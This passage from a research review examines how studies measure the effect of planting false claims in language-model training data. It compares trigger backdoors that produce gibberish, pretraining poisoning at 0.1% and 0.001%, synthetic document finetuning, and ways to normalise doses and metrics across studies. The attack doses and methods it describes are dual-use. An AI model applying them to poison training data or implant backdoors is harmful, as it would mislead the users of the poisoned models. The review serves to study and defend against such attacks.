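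The size of the remaining effect depends on the control. At the end of training, models trained on corrected posts made 48 wrong decisions, which puts the excess at 38 instead of 18. The corrected posts are closer to a truthful control because they cover the same events. But none of the models, including those trained on corrected posts, gave the true number at the end. The 96 decisions also come from 48 replies by three models, so they amount to far fewer than 96 independent observations.

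Planted facts don't always fade this quickly. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* reports that models remembered facts for tens of thousands of training steps when those facts conflicted with common knowledge. Facts that were consistent with what the model knew, or completely random, faded sooner. A small model probably knows little about criminal charges in New South Wales, so the number 183 may not have conflicted with much. That could be one reason it faded within 250 steps.

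### Direct answers that stay correct

In the capital game, Tian and Rizoiu looked separately at the countries where the false statements had failed by the direct test, meaning that the model still preferred the true capital when asked directly. At a dose of 500 false statements per country, this happened in 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run in each of the two smallest models.

In the game, however, false training switched the smallest model's choice from the true to the false capital 63 times, and 26 of these switches involved countries that had passed the direct test. In the 1.5B model, such countries accounted for 12 of 18 switches. When two truthful models played the same games for these countries, one chose the true capital and the other the false one only 3 times on average at the smaller size and 1.5 times at the larger.

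For the smallest model, the direct test therefore barely predicted whether a fact was safe to use. After subtracting the ordinary disagreement between truthful models, the switch rate was 6.1% for countries that passed and 6.6% for those that failed. In the 1.5B model, the rate was higher for countries that passed (2.8%) than for those that failed (0.9%), but that difference could be due to chance.

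The preference margins show how this is possible. In the smallest model, false training moved the average margin per token from −18.4 to −0.15 for the countries that passed and from −16.4 to +0.30 for those that failed. The countries that passed moved slightly further but started further from zero.

The final margins of −0.15 and +0.30 mean that the false capital gets 46% and 57% of the weight split between it and the true one. The direct test therefore put two nearly identical states into opposite categories. Reporting the margins would have shown that false training had almost erased the preference for the truth in both groups.

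But the margin doesn't reliably predict which countries will switch in the game. Across models, doses and runs, its rank correlation with the switches ranged from −0.63 to +0.77. Each correlation compares only 11 countries, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, but researchers can't yet use the margin in place of the game.

A model can write a false answer even when it gives the true one a higher score. In runs with 128 false statements per country, Llama-3.1-8B stated a false capital in 17 written answers, and in ten of those cases the true capital had the higher score. The same happened five times in Gemma and once in Qwen2.5-1.5B. No model wrote the true capital when the false one scored higher. Users could therefore start to see the falsehood at a lower dose than the one at which the false capital outscores the true one.

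### Correct answers after retraining on the truth

A low score in the game can have causes other than a hidden belief in the false capital. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on text that swapped the capitals of 11 countries and contained no true statements about those capitals. They then retrained the model on the true statements for 2,048 steps. On the direct test, the retrained models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons. But they won only 10.8% of their games, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Truthfully trained models that received the same retraining won 88.4%.

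The models chose the false capitals in only 25 of 825 games, compared with about 103 expected from random guessing. If they had retained the false capitals without stating them, they should have chosen them often. Their answers also carried almost no information, since they answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others.

Some questions put the true and false capitals in the same group, so the right answer is the same whichever of the two the model believes. The retrained models got 39.1% of these right, compared with 86.1% for the truthful models after the same retraining. They had lost the ability to answer this type of question, so their low score doesn't measure what they believe.

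Retraining caused most of this damage. Before it, the same false-trained models had won 81–94% of their games. To separate the effect of the true statements from that of extra training, Tian and Rizoiu also gave models the same amount of training on text that left out the 11 countries. They calculated

$$\Delta = (G_P^{\text{true}} - G_P^{\text{other}}) - (G_A^{\text{true}} - G_A^{\text{other}})$$

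where $G$ is the percentage of games won, $P$ is the false-trained model and $A$ is its truthful control. The superscripts show whether the further training used the true statements or the other text. The results were −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points in the three runs, so retraining on the truth did far more harm to models that had first learned the false capitals.

The cause is unclear. The truthful models' weights probably changed less, because those models mostly saw facts they already knew, while the false-trained models had to change what they had learned about 11 countries. But the original false training also required the model to change 11 facts over the same number of steps, and that model could still play.

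The finding is also narrow. Tian and Rizoiu set out to test three models on three kinds of fact. They dropped six of the nine combinations because the models couldn't play the game well enough before any false training. In two of the remaining three, retraining also impaired some or all of the truthful controls. They can attribute the damage to the earlier false training only for Qwen on capitals.

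A second experiment is better evidence of a hidden remnant of the false claim. In it, the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them. After retraining, the models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons and won 82.7% of games. But their median preference margins were only −4.5 to −5.1, compared with −12.9 to −16.8 in the truthful controls, so their preference for the true capital was much weaker. The false capital also made up 31 of the 143 wrong choices in the game, or 22%, whereas random errors would have produced 14%.

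### Words that spread to unrelated answers

Training on a false claim can also affect answers that have no logical connection to it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming. In one of their examples, a model learned from a text about hurricanes that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. It then completed a sentence about polluted water by saying that the water is often muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

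They measured priming and memorisation as ratios of probabilities:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(k \mid T)}{p_{\text{before}}(k \mid T)}\right], \qquad S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(k \mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(k \mid c)}$$

Here $k$ is the keyword, such as "vermilion", and $c$ is the training text that leads up to it. $T$ is the set of other prompts on the same theme, such as the colour of sand, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over them. $S_{\text{mem}}$ is a recall metric because it measures how much more readily the model completes the original sentence. $S_{\text{prime}}$ measures how much more readily the model uses the keyword in response to the prompts in $T$.

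Sun and colleagues trained models on 1,320 texts, one text per experiment. During the first five training steps, priming, a side effect of the training, rose with memorisation in Google's PaLM 2 but not in Llama-7B or Gemma-2B. A recall metric would therefore have been a reasonable guide to priming in PaLM 2 but a poor one in the other two models. The researchers don't know why the models differ.

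Sun and colleagues found that, even in PaLM 2, discarding the largest 8% of the changes to the model's weights reduced priming by a median of 96% while leaving memorisation largely intact. Two versions of a model could therefore have nearly the same recall score but differ 25-fold in priming.

Before training, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its new context. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to cause priming, while more predictable ones caused very little. This pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training batches apart.

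A priming score, like a shift in the preference margin, can be large without any visible effect. But Sun and colleagues also sampled text from the models and found that the keywords appeared more often.

Priming isn't an inference from the planted claim, because nothing about joy implies that water is vermilion. But use metrics can mistake priming for inference. Suppose a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F gives the same temperature when planning a bakery. It may be applying the claim, or it may have become more likely to write "450" in any answer about heat. Asking it about roasting vegetables or firing pottery would help distinguish the two.

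Slocum and colleagues found a related problem in SDF models, whose answers sometimes mentioned the planted claim when the question was only distantly related to it. Adding ordinary web pages to the training text reduced this in most of their tests. Some models' answers also named the planted claim when the question asked which false information they had recently been trained on. They named it about as often when the question asked for true information, so this is weak evidence that the models recognized the claim as false.

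### Probes of neighbouring statements

A linear probe can also test whether training on false claims has changed how a model represents related statements. In one experiment, a researcher used SDF to plant three false claims in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The probe scored each planted claim and 20 likely consequences on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For a claim about a newly discovered dwarf planet, one consequence was that schools had updated their science curricula. The table shows the average change in score.

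| Planted claim | 3B model, claim | 3B model, consequences | 8B model, claim | 8B model, consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking advice | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| New dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

Belief in a false claim's consequences never rose by more than belief in the claim itself, so the experiment offers no example of a claim that affects inferences without being recited. The 8B model came to believe the baking claim, but its belief in the consequences barely changed. This is closer to the usual gap between recalling a claim and using it.

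Part of the change in the consequences' scores may also be unrelated to the planted claims. False training made the 8B model's representations of true and false statements less distinct in general, and the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to 0.67–0.78. Training on mathematics problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so false data isn't the only possible cause. When scores move towards the middle, a consequence that started near 0 can score higher even if the model infers nothing from the planted claim.

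### Facts that the training text never states

A model can also learn a claim that appears in no training document. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five real cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between them and other cities. Each code name appeared in about 5,000 examples, none of which identified the city. The other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, to make the task harder.

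When asked for the real name of a coded city, the models gave the right one 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about typical local food, which require working out the country first. They gave the correct option an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The models did this without writing out any reasoning.

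A researcher who counted only documents that stated the city's identity would measure a dose of zero in this experiment. A study of false claims could undercount the dose in the same way if its training text included indirect evidence for them, such as maintenance records from bakeries whose ovens all run at 450°F. Removing every sentence that states the claim might not reduce the effective dose to zero.

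Some of this learning was visible only in the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. In another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of individual coin flips and asked how likely the coin was to land heads. The models often answered incorrectly. But those trained on a coin with an 80% chance of heads consistently assigned a higher probability to the answer "0.8" than those trained on a 70% coin. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

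These were older models trained on artificial and very uniform data, and the researchers describe the ability as unreliable and sensitive to the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so the ability may improve with scale, although the models could also differ in other ways. Later experiments found broader effects from narrow training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were living in that century, even outside that topic.

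## What published poisoning thresholds measured

Discussions of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in training data to change a model's behaviour, often cite three figures: 250 documents, 0.1% of the training data and 0.001% of the training data. These figures don't show how much false text it takes to make a model believe something. The 250 documents come from experiments that planted no false claim, and neither percentage marks the dose at which adoption begins.

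### 250 documents and gibberish after a trigger

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400–900 random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and write normally otherwise.

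They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means the tokens are on average as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed, so the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents.

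The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model but 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much text. The researchers trained 72 models with three seeds per configuration, so the results are strong evidence that the number of documents matters more than their share for this response. They found the same pattern for a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. It also held when they finetuned chat models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

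None of these responses is a belief metric. A model that writes gibberish after a trigger hasn't adopted any claim, and the success criterion involves no factual question. Souly and colleagues compared each model with itself, with and without the trigger. A belief study can't do this because a planted claim has no trigger to leave out, so measuring the claim's effect requires a second model trained without it.

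### 0.1% of the data and the likelier answer

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained five models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. To plant false claims, they devoted 0.1% of those tokens to short dialogues in which an assistant favours one item in a pair over the other. Fifty of the pairs had a correct answer, and the dialogues always gave the wrong one, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The other fifty pairs were rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, where neither answer is plainly false.

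The researchers then turned the models into chatbots, training them first on example conversations and then on preferred and rejected answers. For ten new questions per pair, they compared the probabilities of two responses, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the names swapped. Because both sentences contain the same words, they have about the same number of tokens, so the choice between summing and averaging the log probabilities hardly matters.

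The poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than unpoisoned models did, for both facts and products. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after chat training, and by that standard a dose of 0.1% is enough. They tested false claims only at that dose, so 0.1% isn't a threshold. They lowered the dose only for an attack that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. That attack still worked at 0.001%, the lower of the paper's two headline figures, but the result doesn't apply to false claims.

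The 0.1% is also the total for all the claims. The paper lists seven poisoning settings, and six of them belong to the other attacks, so a single set of models must have received all 100 pairs. If the pairs had equal shares, each got about a million tokens. At 50 tokens per dialogue, that would be 20,000 dialogues, written from only 40 questions. The dose for one claim could be described as 0.001% of the data, a million tokens, 20,000 exposures or 40 questions.

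Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used a similar test at three doses, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and planted a preference for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They used 20 new questions per pair to measure how often a model gave the higher probability to an answer favouring the planted name.

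Clean models already favoured the planted name 52–55% of the time, since they had to favour one name or the other. At the highest dose, the figure was 72–74%. The result would therefore depend on the cut-off. Defining adoption as a majority of answers would include models that had seen no planted text, while requiring 75% would exclude every model, even at the highest dose.

According to Tian and Rizoiu, *Swallowing the poison pills* (Peng, Wu and Chen, 2025) used another measure, the error rate on questions about the altered facts. This counts every wrong answer, not just the planted one. Suppose a model answers 10% of these questions wrongly before training on false text and 45% afterwards, giving the planted answer to 30% and some other wrong answer to 15%. Both the final error rate and the 35-point increase are higher than the 30% rate of planted answers. The error rate is a reasonable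 measure of damage, but it overstates adoption of the planted answers whenever the training also makes the model worse at recalling facts in general.

### 0.001% of the data and clinicians' judgement

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) planted machine-written medical misinformation in pretraining data. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the same figure and adds that scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

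The metric was clinicians' judgement. Tian and Rizoiu explain that clinicians reviewed the generated passages for harm without knowing which model had written them. Their judgement is much closer to what worries users than a comparison of probabilities is, but it doesn't measure whether the model adopted a particular claim. A passage can be harmful because of an error that nobody planted, and TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the misinformation didn't cover. A model could also repeat a planted falsehood in a passage that a clinician considers harmless.

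Secondhand accounts also leave out the baseline. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at 0.001%, but not how many did in an unpoisoned model. If that figure and the 4.8% increase describe the same experiment, an increase in percentage points would put the baseline at about 2%, meaning that poisoning roughly tripled the rate of bad answers. A relative increase would put the baseline at nearly 7%, meaning that poisoning barely changed the rate. The two figures may also describe different experiments, in which case they can't be combined.

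The researchers were lowering the dose to find the smallest one that does harm, and 0.001% still had an effect. That result is therefore better evidence of an upper limit on the threshold than of the threshold itself.

### The published doses side by side

The table lists these doses alongside those for continued pretraining and SDF. Token counts are approximate, and several were calculated from the experiment's other figures.

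| Study | Training | Planted text | Share of training text | Response measured | Criterion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 0.00016–0.0035% | Perplexity after a trigger | Rise above 50 | Same model without the trigger |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, then chat training | 100 million tokens for 100 pairs | 0.1% | Planted answer likelier than its opposite | Any measurable increase | Unpoisoned model |
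| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining | 2,000 articles, 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Clinicians' judgement of harm | None, increase reported | Unpoisoned model |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining, with and without instruction tuning | 26,000 to 52 million tokens | 0.001–0.1% | Planted preference likelier than its opposite | None, increase reported | Clean model of the same size |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | Continued pretraining | 1,000 sentences per claim, seen three times | 35% for eleven claims | False capital scores higher | Higher score on each question | Matched truthful control |
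| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | Continued pretraining | 100 passages, 4,500 tokens | 1.76% | Answers asserting arson arrests | None, counts reported | Models trained on corrected or neutral text |
| Churina and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 6–11 million tokens for 52 claims | 50–90% | False answer to a question | More than half of answers | Original model and a control without false statements |
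| Slocum and colleagues | SDF | 2,000–10,000 documents, 1–5 million tokens | About half of the documents | Mainly open questions and multiple choice | Start of adoption | Mostly the unmodified model |

The shares range from 0.00016% to 90%, but much of that range comes from differences in training set size. The bushfire passages made up 1.76% of a very short run, while the vaccine misinformation made up 0.001% of a long one. The bushfire dose was therefore 1,760 times larger as a share of the training data, but about 220 times smaller in tokens.

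The number of claims can distort the comparison too. The 0.1% dose used by Zhang and colleagues is a hundred times the 0.001% used by Alber and colleagues, and both worked with training sets of 100 billion tokens. But Zhang and colleagues spread their dose over about 100 pairs, or about a million tokens each. Alber and colleagues used about a million tokens of vaccine misinformation in total, although their articles presumably contained many separate claims.

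The effect of the metric is easiest to see where researchers scored the same models in two ways. The clinicians found harm in models whose benchmark scores hadn't changed. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they tested an attack meant to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Their automatic safety classifier showed no consistent increase in unsafe answers, so by that measure the dose was below the threshold. But the researchers noticed that the trigger often made the text degenerate into nonsense. If they had used perplexity, as they did for the gibberish attack, they might have reported a success at the same dose.

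The plausibility of the claim must matter too, but the pretraining studies don't show how much. A preference for Citroën contradicts no established fact, whereas ranking Mont Blanc above Everest contradicts nearly everything in the training data about mountains. Zhang and colleagues planted both kinds of statement, and both had an effect, but they tested only one dose, so their results can't show whether the false facts would have needed more text than the product preferences to reach the same level. The best evidence is still the SDF work of Slocum and colleagues, in which plausible claims took hold at lower doses than blatant falsehoods.

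#### What happens after the false text

The stage at which a model is trained on false data matters partly because of the training that follows. In SDF, researchers normally test the model right after training it on the false documents. A model poisoned during pretraining usually goes through further training before anyone uses it. To measure how much of the effect remains, Graf and colleagues tested their models before and after instruction tuning on clean conversations.

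At the 0.1% dose, the shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the 65-million-parameter model and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. When the planted text had no labels such as "User" and "Assistant", the larger model's shift fell from 18.2 points to slightly below zero. A 0.1% dose can therefore appear sufficient at one stage and insufficient at the other.

This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted preferences survived chat training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The results are compatible if survival means any measurable increase, since 2.6 points could count as one. The two groups also used different conversations for the later training, which could differ in how much they weaken a planted preference.

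Later training doesn't always weaken false answers. Tian and Rizoiu trained small Qwen models for 2,048 more steps on text that left out the countries with false capitals, and the number of answers opening with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. But Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the trigger for switching to German. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, even though every mixture had reached nearly perfect success before the clean training began. So two models with the same score at the end of poisoning can have different scores later, and researchers who test only once can't detect the difference.

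### Why 250 documents and 2,000–10,000 documents don't conflict

Taken at face value, the gibberish result suggests that SDF researchers use 8 to 40 times more documents than they need, but only about 2.4 to 12 times more tokens. Documents averaged 1,680 tokens in Souly et al. and about 500 in Slocum et al., so the totals are 420,000 tokens and 1–5 million, respectively.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what the model has to learn. A trigger phrase is a rare string, so almost nothing else in the training data affects what the model learns to put after it. The poisoned documents only have to establish a new association, and every random token after the trigger is another example of it. A false claim about cakes or capitals, however, competes with what the model already knows. A 500-token article may also state the claim in only a sentence or two and fill the rest with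 other details, so fewer of its tokens teach the claim directly.

The gibberish test is also easier to pass, because the model only has to produce text that is hard to predict, and almost any random text will do. On an open question, it has to give one particular answer that the judge recognises. Slocum and colleagues also wanted their models to apply the claim elsewhere and defend it, which is harder still.

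The training schedules also differ. Souly and colleagues scattered their 250 documents at random through a whole pretraining run, so most of them probably fell into separate training steps. In the SDF runs, with eight documents per step, 250 documents would fill only about 31 steps. This difference could matter a great deal, because when Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each step of their German experiment, the attack needed more examples to succeed. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. That would fit the results of the SDF runs on plausible claims, where repeating documents worked about as well as adding new ones.

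Finally, SDF trains only a small set of weights added to a finished chat model, while Souly and colleagues trained every weight from scratch. It isn't clear which approach makes a claim easier to plant. A finished model has already learned the concepts in a document about baking, which could help, but it has also learned how hot an oven should be, which could make a false temperature harder to plant.

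The 250-document result and the SDF figure don't contradict each other. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether 250 documents could make a model adopt a claim, and Slocum and colleagues didn't test whether a trigger would fail at that dose.

The two figures are still easy to confuse. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as the target when they estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to reach by posting comments. Their simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the planted text that Souly and colleagues used. The smallest dose in Graf and colleagues' training runs was more than twice as large, at 26,000 tokens, and it shifted preferences by only 3 points. Their estimate may hold for a trigger attack with long documents, but it would be far too low for changing a preference with short comments.

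### Does a fixed number of documents suffice for a belief metric?

Souly and colleagues make their claim about poisoning in general, but they tested only behaviours that follow a trigger. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. To test whether the claim extends to beliefs, researchers would have to hold the amount of false text fixed, vary the amount of other text widely and apply a belief metric. None of the studies in the table set out to do this.

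Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens, and their results can't show whether the share or the amount of poisoned text matters. In the experiments of Churina and colleagues, a higher share of false text also meant more of it and fewer true statements. Alber and colleagues assumed that the share matters, not the amount. TechSpot quotes their estimate that a similar attack on a Llama 2 model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times the 2,000 articles they used for 100 billion tokens, for a training set 20 times as large, whereas 2,000 would still be enough if a fixed number sufficed.

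Slocum and colleagues provide a little evidence within SDF, where adding web pages hardly affected adoption. But those pages only halved the share of false documents, whereas Souly and colleagues varied it more than 20-fold. The main SDF runs also used 40,000 documents, well above the usual threshold, so some dilution would be hard to notice.

Graf and colleagues' results are the most informative, although they report planted text as a share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens is about 40 times the number of parameters times the share. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens at a share of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model on about 284,000 at 0.001%. The table pairs models that received similar amounts of planted text. In each pair, the larger model trained on 9 to 11 times as much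 text overall.

| Planted tokens | Model size | Share | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
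| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |

Before instruction tuning, models with similar amounts of planted text shifted by similar amounts. The agreement in the last four rows is weak evidence for this, because the shift levels off at around 20 points in every model. The first four rows are stronger evidence because they lie on the rising part of the curve, and their shifts differ by 1.6 and 4.8 points. But at a fixed share of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

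The ED50, the dose that produces half the maximum shift (about 10 points), follows the same pattern. Interpolating between the tested doses on a logarithmic scale gives an ED50 of roughly 180,000 to 300,000 tokens in the three smallest models. The other two had already shifted by more than 10 points at their lowest doses, 284,000 and 520,000 tokens. As a share of training data, the ED50 falls from about 0.011% in the smallest model to less than 0.001% in the two largest.

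Some evidence suggests that a roughly constant amount of text is enough to shift a preference in a model that has only been through pretraining. This evidence covers three brand preferences, models with at most 1.3 billion parameters and a recall metric. It concerns the number of tokens rather than the number of different documents, because the planted text repeated 40 examples per pair and the number of different documents hardly varied. Model size rose together with the amount of training text, so larger models may have learned more from each example, which could have cancelled out the dilution.

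The pattern disappears after instruction tuning. In all four pairs, the larger model kept a smaller shift than the smaller model, although it had seen about as much planted text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the dose from 520,000 tokens to 52 million increased the shift only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. If the criterion were a shift of 5 points, the 65-million-parameter model would reach it at 260,000 tokens, and the largest model would not reach it at any tested dose. Differences of two or three points are uncertain with so few questions, but the gap between small and large models appears at every dose except the lowest, where all the shifts are small.

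False facts may also behave differently from triggers and brand preferences. A larger training set contains more true statements about the height of Everest, but no more text about a trigger that the attacker invented. If adoption depends on the balance between false and true statements, as the capital experiments suggest for direct questions, the number of false documents would have to grow with the training set. Larger models might offset this by learning more from each document. No published experiment in the table separates these two effects for a false fact, and there is no test of use metrics across widely different amounts of ordinary text.

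## How to compare studies that used different metrics

Suppose one study finds that 100 documents are enough to plant a false claim, and another finds that it takes 2,000. The researchers may have counted the dose differently, used different metrics or scored the answers by different rules. Or one group's models may really adopt false claims more easily. The procedure below removes the measurement differences step by step to show how much of the gap remains. The order matters because most steps use numbers from the previous step.

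### Put the doses in one unit per claim

The best common unit is usually tokens per claim, with repeats included. There are two ways to calculate it:

$$d = \text{documents per claim} \times \text{tokens per document} \times \text{passes} = \frac{\text{share of false text} \times \text{training tokens}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

If a study reports enough to calculate the false share of both statements and tokens, the two results should agree. In the small Qwen runs of Tian and Rizoiu, the training text had 19,995 true statements and 11,000 false ones, 1,000 for each of eleven countries. So 35.5% of the statements were false, close to the reported 35.0–35.4% of tokens.

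The choice of unit also changes the ratio between two doses. Going from 500 to 1,000 false statements per country doubled the dose in statements but raised the share of false text only from 21% to 35%, a factor of 1.65. It also increased the number of training steps by about a fifth. A reader should therefore note the tokens per claim, the share of false text, the number of different documents, the number of training steps and the amount of true text on the same subject.

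The share of training tokens and the number of distinct documents often change together. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, tested antisocial documents at 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100% of the training tokens. The number of steps stayed fixed, but a higher share also meant more distinct documents, so the results can't show which of the two made the difference.

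None of these units measures how clearly the documents state the claim. Slocum and colleagues took a set of vague and inconsistent documents and had a language model revise them in several ways. Adoption rose substantially when the revised documents stated the claim more directly or were more consistent with the description of the false world. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect. The treatments in two studies may therefore differ even when the number of tokens per claim is the same.

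### Record the metric, the scoring rule and the cut-off

For each threshold, the reader should write down what the model had to do, which answers counted as adoption, how the researchers treated unclear answers, and what cut-off score defined the threshold. Two studies with the same metric may differ only in the cut-off. If both published their dose-response curves, the reader can read off the doses at a shared cut-off and skip the conversion described below.

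The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of model. Tian and Rizoiu asked a false-trained Llama-3.1-8B for the capitals of 12 countries. They counted one false answer when they accepted only a bare city name, and six in the same replies when they also accepted a full sentence stating the false capital. The counts for Gemma-2-9B were 11 and 12. Gemma therefore gave eleven times as many false answers as Llama under the narrower rule, but only twice as many under the broader one. A reader should also record that Tian and Rizoiu added the broader rule after seeing the replies, because a rule chosen at that stage can favour a particular result.

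### Subtract the control

Two scores may have differed before any training. In Sutradhar and Roger, the lenient score (which includes responses that cite the prompt) and the strict score (which excludes them) were 25 points apart after training on 500 documents per fact. They were already 22 points apart in the original model, so training widened the gap by only 3 points. This example only illustrates the subtraction, because the facts were in the prompt and the control was the original model. For planted claims, the score to subtract is that of a matched truthful control.

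Where possible, it is better to do the subtraction separately for each pair of runs before averaging. When Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model was compared with controls that had the same seeds, it chose the false capital more often after false training by an average of 14.4 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With controls that had different seeds, the average was 14.8 points, but the standard deviation was 6.5. But at the lower dose of 500 statements, matched seeds gave the larger spread, so three runs are too few to tell how much matching helps.

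Subtracting the control's score makes no sense if the control can't do the task. In one test, Tian and Rizoiu asked models to reply with A or B to show which group of cities contained a capital. Across 768 prompts, the truthfully trained Llama model gave no valid answers and the false-trained one gave 120. Most of the invalid replies repeated passages from the training text. A reader who subtracted the control's score would conclude that false training had improved the model. The comparison has to exclude such a metric for that model.

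### Rescale by what the metric can register

An increase of 14 points means more on a test where even a well-informed model scores 57% than on one where it scores 100%. In the capital game, where a fixed rule picks a city from the model's answers, the truthful control shows how strongly a well-known fact affects the result. The reader can use it to rescale the effect of the false claim:

$$a = \frac{F_P - F_A}{T_A - F_A}$$

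Here $F_P$ is the percentage of games in which the false-trained model's answers lead to the false capital. $F_A$ is the same percentage for the truthful control, and $T_A$ is the percentage of games in which the control's answers lead to the true capital. If false training has no effect, $a$ is 0. If the false-trained model's answers lead to the false capital as often as the control's answers lead to the true one, $a$ is 1.

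For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, false choices rise from 6.9% to 21.3%, and the truthful control wins 56.5% of its games:

$$a = \frac{21.3 - 6.9}{56.5 - 6.9} = \frac{14.4}{49.6} \approx 29\%$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the result is $(2.8 - 1.1)/(95.8 - 1.1)$, or about 2%.

The 29% can also be read as a mixture. If the model treated the false capital as a known fact in a share $a$ of games and played like the control in the rest, it would choose the false capital in $56.5a + 6.9(1-a)$ percent of games, which equals 21.3 when $a$ is 29%. This is only an interpretation, since the model might instead lean slightly towards the false capital in every game.

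#### Abbott's correction

Toxicologists have used a similar formula since 1925, when W. S. Abbott published it for tests of insecticides. Some insects die during a test even without the poison, so the death rate among treated insects overstates its effect. If $P_T$ is the proportion of treated insects that die and $P_C$ is the proportion in the control group, the corrected effect is

$$\frac{P_T - P_C}{1 - P_C}$$

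The denominator is the proportion of insects that would have survived without the poison. Dividing by it assumes that the highest possible response is 100%, which is reasonable for insects because a large enough dose kills all of them. In the game, even a model that can name the capital correctly may not win every time, so the rescaling above replaces the 1 in this denominator with the control's win rate. The table compares the two corrections at 1,000 false statements per country.

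| Model | Increase in false choices (points) | Abbott's correction | Rescaled by control's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.4 | 15.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.0 | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.3 | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
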